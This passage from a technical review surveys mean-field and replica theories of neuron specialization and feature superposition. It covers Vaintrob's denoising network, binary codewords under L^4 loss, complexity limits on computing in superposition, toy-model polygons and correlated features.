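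The theorem also requires a fixed depth, and the exponents in its bounds grow with depth, so the guarantees become useless for deep networks. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The theorem further assumes that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical algorithms do this.

The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent can be large. In the comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a post about the same work, Hänni said that Bayesian learning can learn the parity of 1,000 bits but gradient descent cannot. Vaintrob added that gradient methods work in practice on an easier version, in which the network must also output the parities of smaller groups of bits. The network can then build up the full parity in steps.

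### When a few neurons do the work

The mean-field argument assumes that removing one neuron barely changes the output. This assumption fails if a few neurons compute most of the function. Göring and colleagues trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons on the parity of 4 inputs out of 35. In a network that had learned the task, only 9 neurons were strongly correlated with the target.

They attribute this to competition during training. A neuron that starts slightly better aligned with the target receives a stronger gradient and improves faster. This reduces the error that drives the training of all the neurons, so the others receive weaker gradients, and weight decay keeps them small.

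Independent draws from one distribution poorly describe a layer with only a few specialized neurons. If a sample had 9 specialized neurons on average, it would contain about 6 to 12, and the output would vary by a third. In a real network, the neurons adjust to one another so that their total contribution is right. The relevant sample size is the number of specialized neurons, regardless of the layer's width.

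The basic mean-field theory predicts roughly when the network starts to learn parity, but it greatly underestimates the improvement afterwards. Göring and colleagues fixed this by giving each input its own weight penalty, which adapts to the data. If the weights on an input grow, its penalty falls, so they can grow further. The revised theory closely matches the measured error across a range of noise levels and dataset sizes. It still treats neurons as independent given the averages, so the original theory failed partly because it had too few order parameters. The revision suits tasks where only a few inputs matter, and Göring and colleagues leave more distributed representations as an open problem.

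In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) estimate how many neurons specialize. They let each neuron follow one of three patterns: it can remain random, as in the Gaussian-process limit; remain Gaussian but vary more along a useful direction; or specialize by aligning with one direction. They then compare how probable each combination of patterns is in a random network, since more probable solutions need fewer examples.

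Suppose that the target depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional input and that M of the m neurons lock onto it. Each of these neurons adds a cost of order d. Producing the target from the specialized neurons costs about m/M, because a larger group needs smaller output weights. The total is

Md + m/M,

which is smallest at M = √(m/d). With 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs, about 10 neurons specialize, up to a constant factor. Their number increases with the width, but their share of the layer shrinks towards zero. In trained two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded activation function, Rubin and colleagues found that the number of specialized neurons did grow in proportion to √(m/d).

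This estimate uses the standard scaling of the weights. In the mean-field calculation for modular addition, by contrast, the neurons that carry waves eventually dominate the layer. For a ReLU network that learns parity, Rubin and colleagues predict a finite number of specialized neurons that does not grow with the width, so widening the network would not add more of them to average over.

The activation function affects how large a weight penalty the network incurs when one neuron specializes. In the mean-field scaling, a neuron that supplies the whole output needs aφ(v · x) to be of order m. If φ is at most 1, the output weight a must be about m, which gives a penalty of m²/2. Sharing the output among all m neurons gives a penalty of only about m/2. A ReLU neuron can instead make both a and v about √m, for a total penalty of about m, which is no more than the penalty when m ReLU neurons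 share the output. The bounded activation in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem thus rules out the lowest-penalty way for a neuron to specialize.

Rubin and colleagues describe their method as heuristic. It predicts how quantities scale but not their exact values. They say the cases it does not yet cover include interactions between many features, as in superposition.

### Width in proportion to the inputs

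Replica calculations can describe specialization without assuming an excess of neurons. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a "student" network that learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" network of the same size. The width m and the number of inputs d grow at a fixed ratio, and the number of examples grows as d², in proportion to the number of weights.

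With few examples, the student matches only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. Matching these improves its predictions, but its neurons do not resemble individual teacher neurons. Once the number of examples passes a threshold, student neurons begin to specialize, meaning that they align with particular teacher neurons. They align first with the teacher neurons that have the largest output weights, because those affect the labels most. If all the output weights are equal, almost all the neurons specialize together. In the wide networks of Rubin and colleagues, only a small minority specializes.

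The order parameters are the quality of the matched combinations and the overlap between student and teacher neurons, which can differ for each size of output weight. The theory agrees well with simulations before specialization sets in, for both binary and Gaussian weights. The specialized solution can be much harder to find than to predict. For some targets, training time with the Adam optimizer grew exponentially with d, and another algorithm got stuck in worse solutions.

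The ratio m/d can exceed one, in which case the teacher has more neurons than inputs and its weight vectors must overlap, as feature directions do at a load above one. But the student has a neuron for every teacher neuron, so its hidden layer does not have to compress anything. The calculation shows that a theory of neurons does not need a large excess of width, but the calculation does not cover a layer with fewer neurons than features.

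It also requires more than the usual mean-field equations. In most mean-field models, the replica and cavity methods agree because each component becomes independent once a few averages are known. Barbier and colleagues do not expect the standard cavity method, which isolates a single variable, to be exact here. Their formula contains an integral over whole matrices, which describes how the weights of all the neurons combine, and an equation for a single weight in an average background cannot replace it.

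## A denoising network with three times more features than neurons

In January 2026, Vaintrob and collaborators applied mean-field ideas to a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features. Their network uses 1,024 hidden neurons to remove noise from a list of 3,072 feature values. The trained weights look disordered, even though all features play the same role in the task and the training data are effectively unlimited. Vaintrob attributes the disorder to superposition itself.

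### The task and the network

In each input, two or three of the 3,072 numbers are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise on all of them. The network has to return the clean list, which amounts to rounding every number to the nearest integer. It computes

yᵢ = Σₐ vᵢₐ φ(Σⱼ wⱼₐxⱼ), with φ(t) = tanh³ t,

where wⱼₐ is the encoder weight from feature j to neuron a, and vᵢₐ is the decoder weight from neuron a to output i. The nonlinearity acts on the hidden neurons, as in most networks, whereas the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues applies it to the outputs.

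Vaintrob chose this unusual activation function to keep the theory simple. It is an odd function, bounded and flat at zero. The flatness means that a neuron almost ignores weak input even without a bias. An input of 0.1 gives an output of 0.001, while an input of 1.5 gives 0.74. The bound makes individual neurons less likely to specialize, and mean-field theory handles specialization badly.

Vaintrob also rebalanced the loss, presumably by giving errors on active features more weight, because ordinary squared error rewards a useless network that always returns zero. Nearly every correct output is 0, so such a network has a squared error of only 2 on an input with two active features. Projecting onto random directions would be worse, since the interference alone would add about 6.

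### Sharp values and blurred clusters

Each pair of a feature and a neuron has one encoder weight and one decoder weight, so we can plot it as a point in the plane. The network has about 3.1 million of these points. For comparison, Vaintrob and collaborators trained a network with the same number of weights but more neurons than features. The weights of this second network take only five values, apart from small numerical errors. Each of its neurons handles at most one feature, and a feature may have several neurons. The number of features with one neuron, with two and so on determines the network up to relabeling features and neurons or flipping signs, which doesn't change the loss.

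With superposition, the points form a similar coarse arrangement, but each sharp value spreads into a cloud. In a smaller version of the network, most encoder weights lie near 0 and the others near 1.5 or −1.5. Vaintrob first explains which cluster each weight belongs to, then its exact position within the cluster.

### A frozen pattern

The first step is to write each encoder weight as roughly 1.5 times sⱼₐ, where sⱼₐ is −1, 0 or 1. Every feature would be easier to read with its own neurons, but with three features per neuron, some have to share. Separating two features moves at least one of them onto neurons that others already use, which is frustration in the spin-glass sense.

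A simplified mean-field theory suggests that a random pattern, in which each sⱼₐ is nonzero with a suitable probability q independently of the others, is optimal up to small errors.

Vaintrob also requires all the nonzero weights into one neuron to have the same sign, probably because active features are always positive. If two of them entered a neuron with weights 1.5 and −1.5, they would cancel and the neuron would respond to neither. Which sign a neuron has doesn't matter, because φ is odd and reversing every weight of a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. The frustration is therefore in the choice of which features each neuron handles, and the pattern amounts to a random set of neurons for each feature.

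Suppose q is 3 percent. Each feature then uses about 31 neurons, each neuron handles about 92 features, and two features share about one neuron on average. There are roughly 2 to the power 610,000 typical patterns of this kind. Relabelling features and neurons accounts for a factor of at most 2 to the power 40,000, so the nearly optimal patterns are not just relabellings of one solution.

### Small shifts within the clusters

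The second step is to hold the pattern fixed and look for the best weights near it. Each pattern usually has only one local minimum. If the pattern were perfectly regular, all nonzero encoder weights would have the same surroundings and the same best value. In a random pattern with q at 3 percent, the number of features per neuron varies by about 9, and some pairs of features share three neurons while others share none, so each weight's best value depends on its own surroundings.

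The adjustment is a sum of many small effects, so it should approach a Gaussian distribution as the network grows. Physicists call such fixed disturbances pinning fields, and Vaintrob compares them to the effect of impurities on electrons in a semiconductor.

This disorder comes from training, unlike the disorder in a spin glass or a Hopfield network, so the theory also has to derive its distribution.

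The Gaussian prediction is only partly right. The central cluster looks roughly Gaussian, but the two outer clusters have further structure and may each contain two kinds of points. Vaintrob suggests that the simple theory misses some regularity in the pattern, and that the network is barely large enough for the theory to apply. Training larger networks with the same load could distinguish between these explanations, since an effect of small network size should fade.

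The quantitative theory is hard to assess because no full account seems to have been published. Vaintrob reports good agreement between the predicted and trained weights but has not released the derivation, and a formal paper planned for 2026 has not appeared. The latest public source is a September talk, *Statistical theory of learning sparse structure*, in which Vaintrob (2026) also discussed similar structure in the activations of real language models. The abstract includes no measurements.

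### When weights come in pairs

Vaintrob also trained a version with a more common activation and loss: a GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and a softmax loss, which turns the outputs into probabilities that sum to one. The weights again form clouds, but they are no longer drawn independently. A point in one small cloud is paired with a point in a larger one.

In the simpler theory, the component that responds to the average background is a single point, with one encoder weight and one decoder weight. If points come in pairs, the theory needs a joint distribution over all four weights in a pair. Vaintrob calls this a two-particle mean-field theory. It is like going from a gas of single atoms to a gas of two-atom molecules, where the position of one atom roughly determines the position of the other. Averaging over a large system still works, but the average is over pairs instead of single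 points.

Near the boundary of superposition, with 768 features and 512 neurons, the GELU network shows an intricate regular structure that Vaintrob cannot model. There are exactly three features for every two neurons, so small repeating groups could fill the layer, as polygons do in small autoencoders. Nobody has shown that such groups form here. Still, the regular structure suggests that random patterns describe the network better when packing is heavy than when it is light.

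### Circuits that regularize one another

A network usually performs many small computations at once, and Vaintrob proposes that the circuits responsible for them regularize one another when they share neurons. We can see how this might work in the denoising network. When feature j is active, neuron a adds vᵢₐφ(wⱼₐ) to the output of every other feature i. If these contributions average to zero and are independent from neuron to neuron, the total squared interference from feature j is about

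Σₐ λₐ φ(wⱼₐ)², with λₐ = Σᵢ vᵢₐ².

Feature j therefore incurs a penalty for each neuron it uses, much as under weight decay, and the other features determine the size of the penalty. Their decoder weights in turn depend on the penalties on those features, so the λₐ must satisfy a self-consistency equation.

Extra regularization can move a wide network from the Gaussian-process limit to the mean-field limit. Vaintrob proposes that many circuits in superposition can each be strongly regularized even if the network as a whole is not. Each circuit would then behave as if it had its own mean field and a practically infinite number of neurons, even though the layer is crowded.

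*Mean field sequence* describes the denoising work as fitting wide-network theory, or "a small extension of it". The extension matters for superposition because it adds the interference that an infinite-width average leaves out. If the extension is correct, the method needs only enough neurons for each circuit and enough circuits to make their combined effect predictable, so it does not require more neurons than features.

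This is still mostly conjecture. Vaintrob thinks the idea can be worked out fully for the denoising network, but that analysis is unpublished. Vaintrob also expects exceptions, such as circuits that depend on one or a few specialized neurons.

### Binary codewords in a smaller network

Independent work supports the idea that each feature gets its own set of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature is active with probability 0.02 and takes a value between −1 and 1 when active. Braun and colleagues introduced a version of this task in 2025, but Bhagat and colleagues showed that the advantage of Braun's network came from a connection that bypassed the neurons and mixed the features, not from superposition.

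Even without that connection, a network trained with squared error computes half of the features perfectly and ignores the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of the features, which corresponds to errors about 2.3 times smaller because the loss is a fourth power. Every exponent they tried above 2 gave the same kind of solution.

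The encoder weights again form clusters. Each feature connects to a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons with weights of about 0.34, and to the other neurons with weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's codeword of equal length, the decoder's largest output always switched to the other feature.

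A rough calculation shows why the fourth power leads to codewords of this length. Suppose each codeword is a random set of K neurons and the decoder averages over them. An active feature that shares s neurons with another then adds s/K to the other's reading. With 50 neurons, the mean fourth power of s/K is 0.020 for K = 1, falls to a minimum of 0.0029 at K = 5 and rises to 0.0056 at K = 10. The mean square, by contrast, is lowest at K = 1. The calculation ignores the ReLU and the actual decoder but gives nearly the right length.

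Once we know the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the overall scale of the decoder. The decoder is close to the pseudoinverse of the encoder, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing it. The table shows the loss of networks built this way, relative to that of the trained network.

| Codewords | Encoder weights | Relative loss |
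|---|---|---|
| Random, K = 5 | Two values | 1.90 |
| Random, with every neuron in equally many codewords, K = 5 | Two values | 1.67 |
| Same, with overlaps reduced | Two values | 1.12 |
| From the trained network | Two values | 1.13 |
| From the trained network | Fitted individually | 1.05 |

A designed code works as well as the learned one, so the exact pattern carries little information, but a purely random code does noticeably worse. This is consistent with Vaintrob's claim that random patterns are almost optimal, which concerns large networks, where the overlaps average out. With 50 neurons and two active features, one unlucky overlap makes a large difference.

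Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not fully explain why the weights inside codewords vary by about 17 percent. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. But the weights vary almost as much in designed codes where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. Vaintrob's second step may explain this, since the overlaps between codewords still differ and would shift each weight slightly. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explanation predicts the right amount of variation.

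### Why a network would need to remove noise

The denoising task comes from a theory of how networks compute with features in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of n features. The AND is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or about n²/2 in total.

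The construction connects each feature to a random subset of the neurons and gives every neuron a bias of −1, so a neuron activates only if at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, we average over the neurons connected to both. Other active features rarely reach the same neurons, so the interference is small. If each feature arrives as a separate input, the width grows only as a power of log n for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error. If the inputs are already in superposition, the theorem requires a width of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the abstract gives the more conservative n^(2/3).

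A deep network has to repeat this many times, and the interference from each layer can grow in the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that return the same features with less interference. These correction layers work for up to about m^1.5 features in a layer of width m, which gives deep networks a width of order n^(2/3). At m = 1,024, the limit is about 33,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is ten times the number in Vaintrob's experiment. That experiment tests whether training can find such a layer.

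Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small hardly affected its output, but they call this weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which suggest that large models correct errors in specific features.

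### Limits on computing in superposition

A layer can represent exponentially many features in principle, but it cannot compute that many. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved this by counting. Specifying an ordered choice of F different ANDs takes about F log F bits, and a layer with m neurons has about m² weights, each with a fixed number of bits. So m must be at least of order √(F log F), and a layer can compute at most about m²/log m features. The argument applies to any architecture that can implement every such choice by changing its weights, even if only two features are active at a time. It does not restrict a network that computes one fixed set of ANDs.

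Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a width of order √F log F. These networks make no errors, so many layers can be stacked. The load can therefore be far above one for computation as well as storage, but it can grow only about as fast as the width.

These results leave out the constants, which determine whether superposition is practical at a given size. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) calculates them for a simpler problem. The layer holds n features in random directions, k of which are active, and each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which projects onto the sum of the pair's two directions. The result is the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2) plus interference, so a natural threshold is 3/2. A higher threshold can be better, because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two and cause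 more false positives.

The table applies their leading-order formulas to two cases. The formulas assume many active features, so the second column is only a rough guide.

| Requirement | Width for k = 50, n = 10,000 | Width for k = 5, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors near zero, threshold 3/2 | 10,500 | 1,230 |
| All outputs probably right, threshold 3/2 | 10,000 | 990 |
| Expected errors near zero, best threshold | 8,200 | 650 |
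| All outputs probably right, best threshold | 8,000 | 570 |

Reading every pair in one step allows almost no superposition when 50 of 10,000 features are active, but the load can exceed 800 when 5 of a million are active. As in the theories of storage, the number of active features matters much more than the total number.

Keeping the expected number of errors small requires a larger width than producing correct output on most inputs, because different pairs share readings. If one inactive feature receives unusually strong interference, it can spoil its pairs with many active features. Such events are rare, but they cause so many errors that they dominate the average. Li and colleagues compare this to disordered systems, where rare draws of the disorder can dominate the average of the partition function Z but not that of log Z. A theory that treats each pair separately can therefore give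 the correct expected number of errors but the wrong probability that the whole layer is correct.

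## Few active features, small layers and correlated features

The theories of trained autoencoders treat interference as Gaussian noise. This approximation can fail when few features are active, when the layer is very small or when features are correlated, no matter how many features there are.

### When few features are active

In a layer with random directions, if K features are active, the interference on an inactive feature is a sum of K terms cv, where c is an overlap and v is an active value. We assume that the overlaps are Gaussian with variance 1/m and that the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. For rare independent features, K follows a Poisson distribution with mean E.

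For such a sum, the variance is E⟨c²⟩⟨v²⟩, and the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian, is E⟨c⁴⟩⟨v⁴⟩. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are:

E⟨c⁴⟩⟨v⁴⟩ / (E⟨c²⟩⟨v²⟩)² = 3 × 1.8 / E = 5.4/E.

The 3 is the ratio ⟨c⁴⟩/⟨c²⟩² for a Gaussian, and the 1.8 is (16/5)/(4/3)² for the active values. The excess kurtosis is 0.11 with 50 features active on average and 5.4 with one. The result does not contain n or m. Adding features at a fixed active count changes which ones interfere but does not add terms to the sum. At E = 1, 37 percent of inputs have no active features and therefore no interference.

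If K, the number of active features, were always equal to E, the excess kurtosis would be 2.4/E. The other 3/E comes from variation in K. The theory of Guo and colleagues accounts for the 3/E but not for the rest, because it uses a separate Gaussian for each value of K and then averages over K. When they reconstructed the interference from trained overlaps, they fixed K at 10 and found a nearly Gaussian shape in narrow layers. Fixing K removes more than half of the excess, so this check is easier to pass than one in which K varies.

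A test that uses only the weights can fail to detect that too few features are active. The ratio that Cowsik and colleagues computed for each row of weights can be as low as 0.01 with 8,192 features, no matter how rarely the features fire. Their conclusion holds in the limit they study because the number of active features also grows in that limit. They suggest that the weights of their smallest networks are uneven because the matrix is small, but having few active features could also contribute, since 128 features with a firing probability of 0.01 give an average of only 1.3 active at a time.

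The tails of the interference distribution matter because only the largest positive values get past the negative bias and the ReLU. The table shows how often the interference exceeds a threshold when the feature directions are random.

| Threshold | Gaussian | E = 50 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.17% | 1.1% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.3% |

With 10,000 features and a threshold of four standard deviations, the Gaussian approximation predicts about one false positive every three inputs. At E = 1 the true average is about 30 per input, and the false positives are unevenly distributed across inputs. An input with no active features produces none, while one with a single active feature of value 2 produces about 100. Sparser features also require a higher threshold, where the approximation is less accurate.

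The table applies to random directions. Training gave the networks of Guo and colleagues a lighter positive tail, and a network with few active features may also do better with individually chosen overlaps.

### Pairs, pentagons and hexagons

In small networks, training sets the direction of each feature individually. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was zero on 80 percent of inputs, it kept four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Other small networks produced triangles and tetrahedra.

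Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the loss exactly for inputs with a single active feature. Suppose that feature j has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, its overlap with feature i is g = wᵢ · wⱼ, and the bias b of readout i is not positive. The average squared error of readout i is then

(g + b)³ / (3g) if g > −b, and 0 otherwise.

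Positive overlaps too small to overcome the bias therefore add nothing to the loss, just like negative ones. The total loss is the sum of these terms over all pairs plus each active feature's own error. This calculation does not average over interferers, and the mean squared overlap does not determine the result.

The arrangement of features can strongly affect the loss. For example, six features in a plane can form a regular hexagon or a triangle with two features on each corner. Both are tight frames with the same mean squared overlap, so a theory based on the variance alone predicts the same loss for both. The hexagon has a loss of 0.048 with the best length and bias. In the doubled triangle, no decoder can determine which of the two features on a corner is active. The best decoder gives each feature half the value, for a loss of 0.167, about 3.5 times as much.

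Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on it. They conjecture that, with more than eight features, a polygon that includes every feature is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four. A polygon can also leave features out. With six features, a square leaves out two and has a loss of 0.111, while a pentagon leaves out one and has a loss of 0.069.

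They also studied how much data a network needs before it prefers the better arrangement. With P training examples, Bayesian learning favours the arrangement with the lowest value of roughly

PL/2 + λ ln P,

where L is the loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent weight changes that affect the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon fixes the direction, length and bias of one more feature. Ignoring constants, the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at around 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues observed this switch when they sampled from the Bayesian posterior. Ordinary training showed a similar progression from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. For large autoencoders, nobody seems to have done the corresponding calculation.

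### What eigenvalues reveal about the shapes

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, looked for a description of these shapes that also works in larger layers. They study the frame operator

F = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ,

an m-by-m matrix that does not change when we relabel the features. Its eigenvalues show how much total squared length the features have along different directions of the layer.

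Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis of the pair. Elhage and colleagues had defined the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

This fraction is 2/3 for each corner of the triangle and 1/2 for each member of the pair, so the five fractions add up to 3, the width of the layer.

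The fractions cannot add up to more than the width, m. Ivanov and colleagues proved that when the sum reaches this limit, every feature direction is an eigenvector of F. Features with different eigenvalues then have perpendicular directions and do not interfere, while features that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame in their own part of the layer. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that each Dᵢ is at most the feature's leverage score. These scores add up to m, so the fractions can add up to m only if every Dᵢ equals its feature's leverage score.

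The experiments covered 3,200 trained autoencoders with 1,024 independent features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 99 percent. In every autoencoder, the fractions added up to nearly the full width, with slightly larger deviations when features were very sparse.

A single disordered tight frame containing all 1,024 features also reaches the limit, so this result does not show that large layers consist of small polygons. In such a frame, F is a multiple of the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector, and each feature occupies m/n of a dimension. Cowsik and colleagues assume this arrangement in their three-parameter theory, so the result supports that theory at least as well as it supports a layer of polygons.

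The eigenvalues of F do not identify the shape either, because the hexagon and the doubled triangle have the same F. Ivanov and colleagues note that a tight frame determines the shape only for simplices, such as the triangle and the tetrahedron. For other shapes, they compare the eigenvectors of the overlap matrix WᵀW with those of known symmetric arrangements. They have confirmed only in toy models that the fractions fill the available width.

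### When interference helps

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish between features that share dimensions to save space and features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. Their trained networks can show only the first kind because the features were independent.

Interference can be useful when features are correlated. Suppose that k features always fire together with value 1, and we give them all the same direction, with squared length 1/k. Each readout then receives 1/k from its own feature and (k − 1)/k in interference from the others, which add up to the correct value without a ReLU. The squared lengths of the k directions sum to 1, compared with k if each direction had length one. However, if one of the features fires alone, all k readouts return 1/k.

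*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this example. If the feature values always lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a linear autoencoder of width m can reproduce them exactly. The interference on feature i is then (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ, which is proportional to the feature's own value. The limit of m/n on the fraction of variance that a linear decoder explains doesn't apply here, because it assumes uncorrelated features. The feature directions in this solution have a total squared length of m, compared with about n when a ReLU filters out interference. Weight decay penalizes squared length, so it favours the solution with helpful interference.

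Prieto and colleagues first trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations form a ring. A linear autoencoder always arranged the features in that ring. An autoencoder with a ReLU did the same at widths below 6, but from width 6 to 10 it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. At width 12, each feature had its own dimension.

They then used real text, taking as features the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each example recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. At a width of 200, words with related meanings had similar directions. This clustering weakened at a width of 800 but returned when they added weight decay.

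At a width of 1,000, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto their two main axes of variation. A linear readout explained 98 percent of each month's variance. Prieto and colleagues take this as evidence of what they call linear superposition, because no two months had perpendicular directions. But a word that had almost a dimension to itself, and overlapped only slightly with other words, would also pass this test. Their count at a width of 800 has the same problem. The 522 most frequent words could be read linearly and 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder, but frequent words are also the most likely to get nearly their own dimensions.

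Prieto and colleagues' test with words related to the Beatles is more convincing. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the autoencoder barely reconstructed it. In real examples, the autoencoder explained more than half of the word's variance, and in 81 percent of the validation examples containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. The network therefore uses helpful interference and filters out harmful interference for the same word. Prieto and colleagues do not have a theory of when each mechanism dominates.

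Circles and maps can also appear without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities occurred more than once, but the network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear readout recovered the positions of cities that were not used to fit it. This map comes from two numerical features that the task requires. A regular pattern in the feature directions is therefore weak evidence of helpful interference unless the correlations in the data have a matching pattern.

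### Mean-field methods for correlated features

Even a tiny correlation can matter if all pairs of features share it. Guo and colleagues first drew the number of active features K from a broad distribution and then chose the features at random. The excess kurtosis of the interference for random directions becomes

2.4/E + 3Var(K)/E².

One of their settings has 10,000 features, E = 20 and Var(K) = 200. The excess is 1.6, compared with 0.27 for independent features, even though the correlation between any two features is only about 0.001. If the standard deviation of K grows in proportion to E, the excess does not vanish as E increases.

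Mean-field theory can still handle this case because one number, K, accounts for the whole correlation. Guo and colleagues average over K in their theory and reproduce the trends in the trained networks, where the critical width and the loss of wide networks both increase with Var(K). But when all features fire together with equal values, a width of one is enough. Weak correlation spread over all features therefore makes representation harder, while correlation strong enough to make features redundant makes it easier.

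When feature values have more structured correlations and we know their covariance, we can rotate them into uncorrelated combinations with unequal variances and derive a self-consistency equation for each combination. This works well for linear readouts with a squared error. Clark and Sompolinsky use separate equations of this kind for ridge regression, and write that their cavity derivations extend naturally to data with correlated features. A ReLU is harder to treat because it acts on individual features and so mixes the combinations again.

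Another extension treats correlated features in groups. Clark and Sompolinsky add a whole group of related points at a time to calculate how many such groups a perceptron can classify. The new component is a list of numbers, and its reaction term is a small matrix. We could treat the months as one group, calculating their effects on one another exactly and replacing the interference from all other words with Gaussian noise. The groups have to be small, known in advance and only weakly related to one another.

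Broad topics that affect thousands of words need different treatment. The Hopfield calculation keeps the overlap with the recalled pattern as a separate order parameter and averages over the other patterns. A theory of text could treat a few topics the same way if the words are nearly independent given the topics.

A third approach allows the matrix of overlaps to have any eigenvalues but assumes its eigenvectors are random. Giorgio Parisi and Marc Potters derived mean-field equations for spin models of this kind in 1995. The reaction term follows from the eigenvalues, so the method can describe a tight frame as well as independent directions. But training on text aligns the leading eigenvectors with groups of related words, so they are no longer random. The method also cannot distinguish the hexagon from the doubled triangle, because they have the same eigenvalues.

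None of these extensions covers features that belong to several overlapping groups. In the text experiments, for example, "December" is related both to the other months and to "Christmas". Cowsik and colleagues suggest starting with data whose correlations form a sparse network, in which each feature is related to only a few others. The cavity method can handle such networks if they have few short loops, but it has to track whole probability distributions instead of a few averages. For a trained autoencoder, such a theory would also have to predict which related features share directions, since the autoencoder learns the directions from the correlations.
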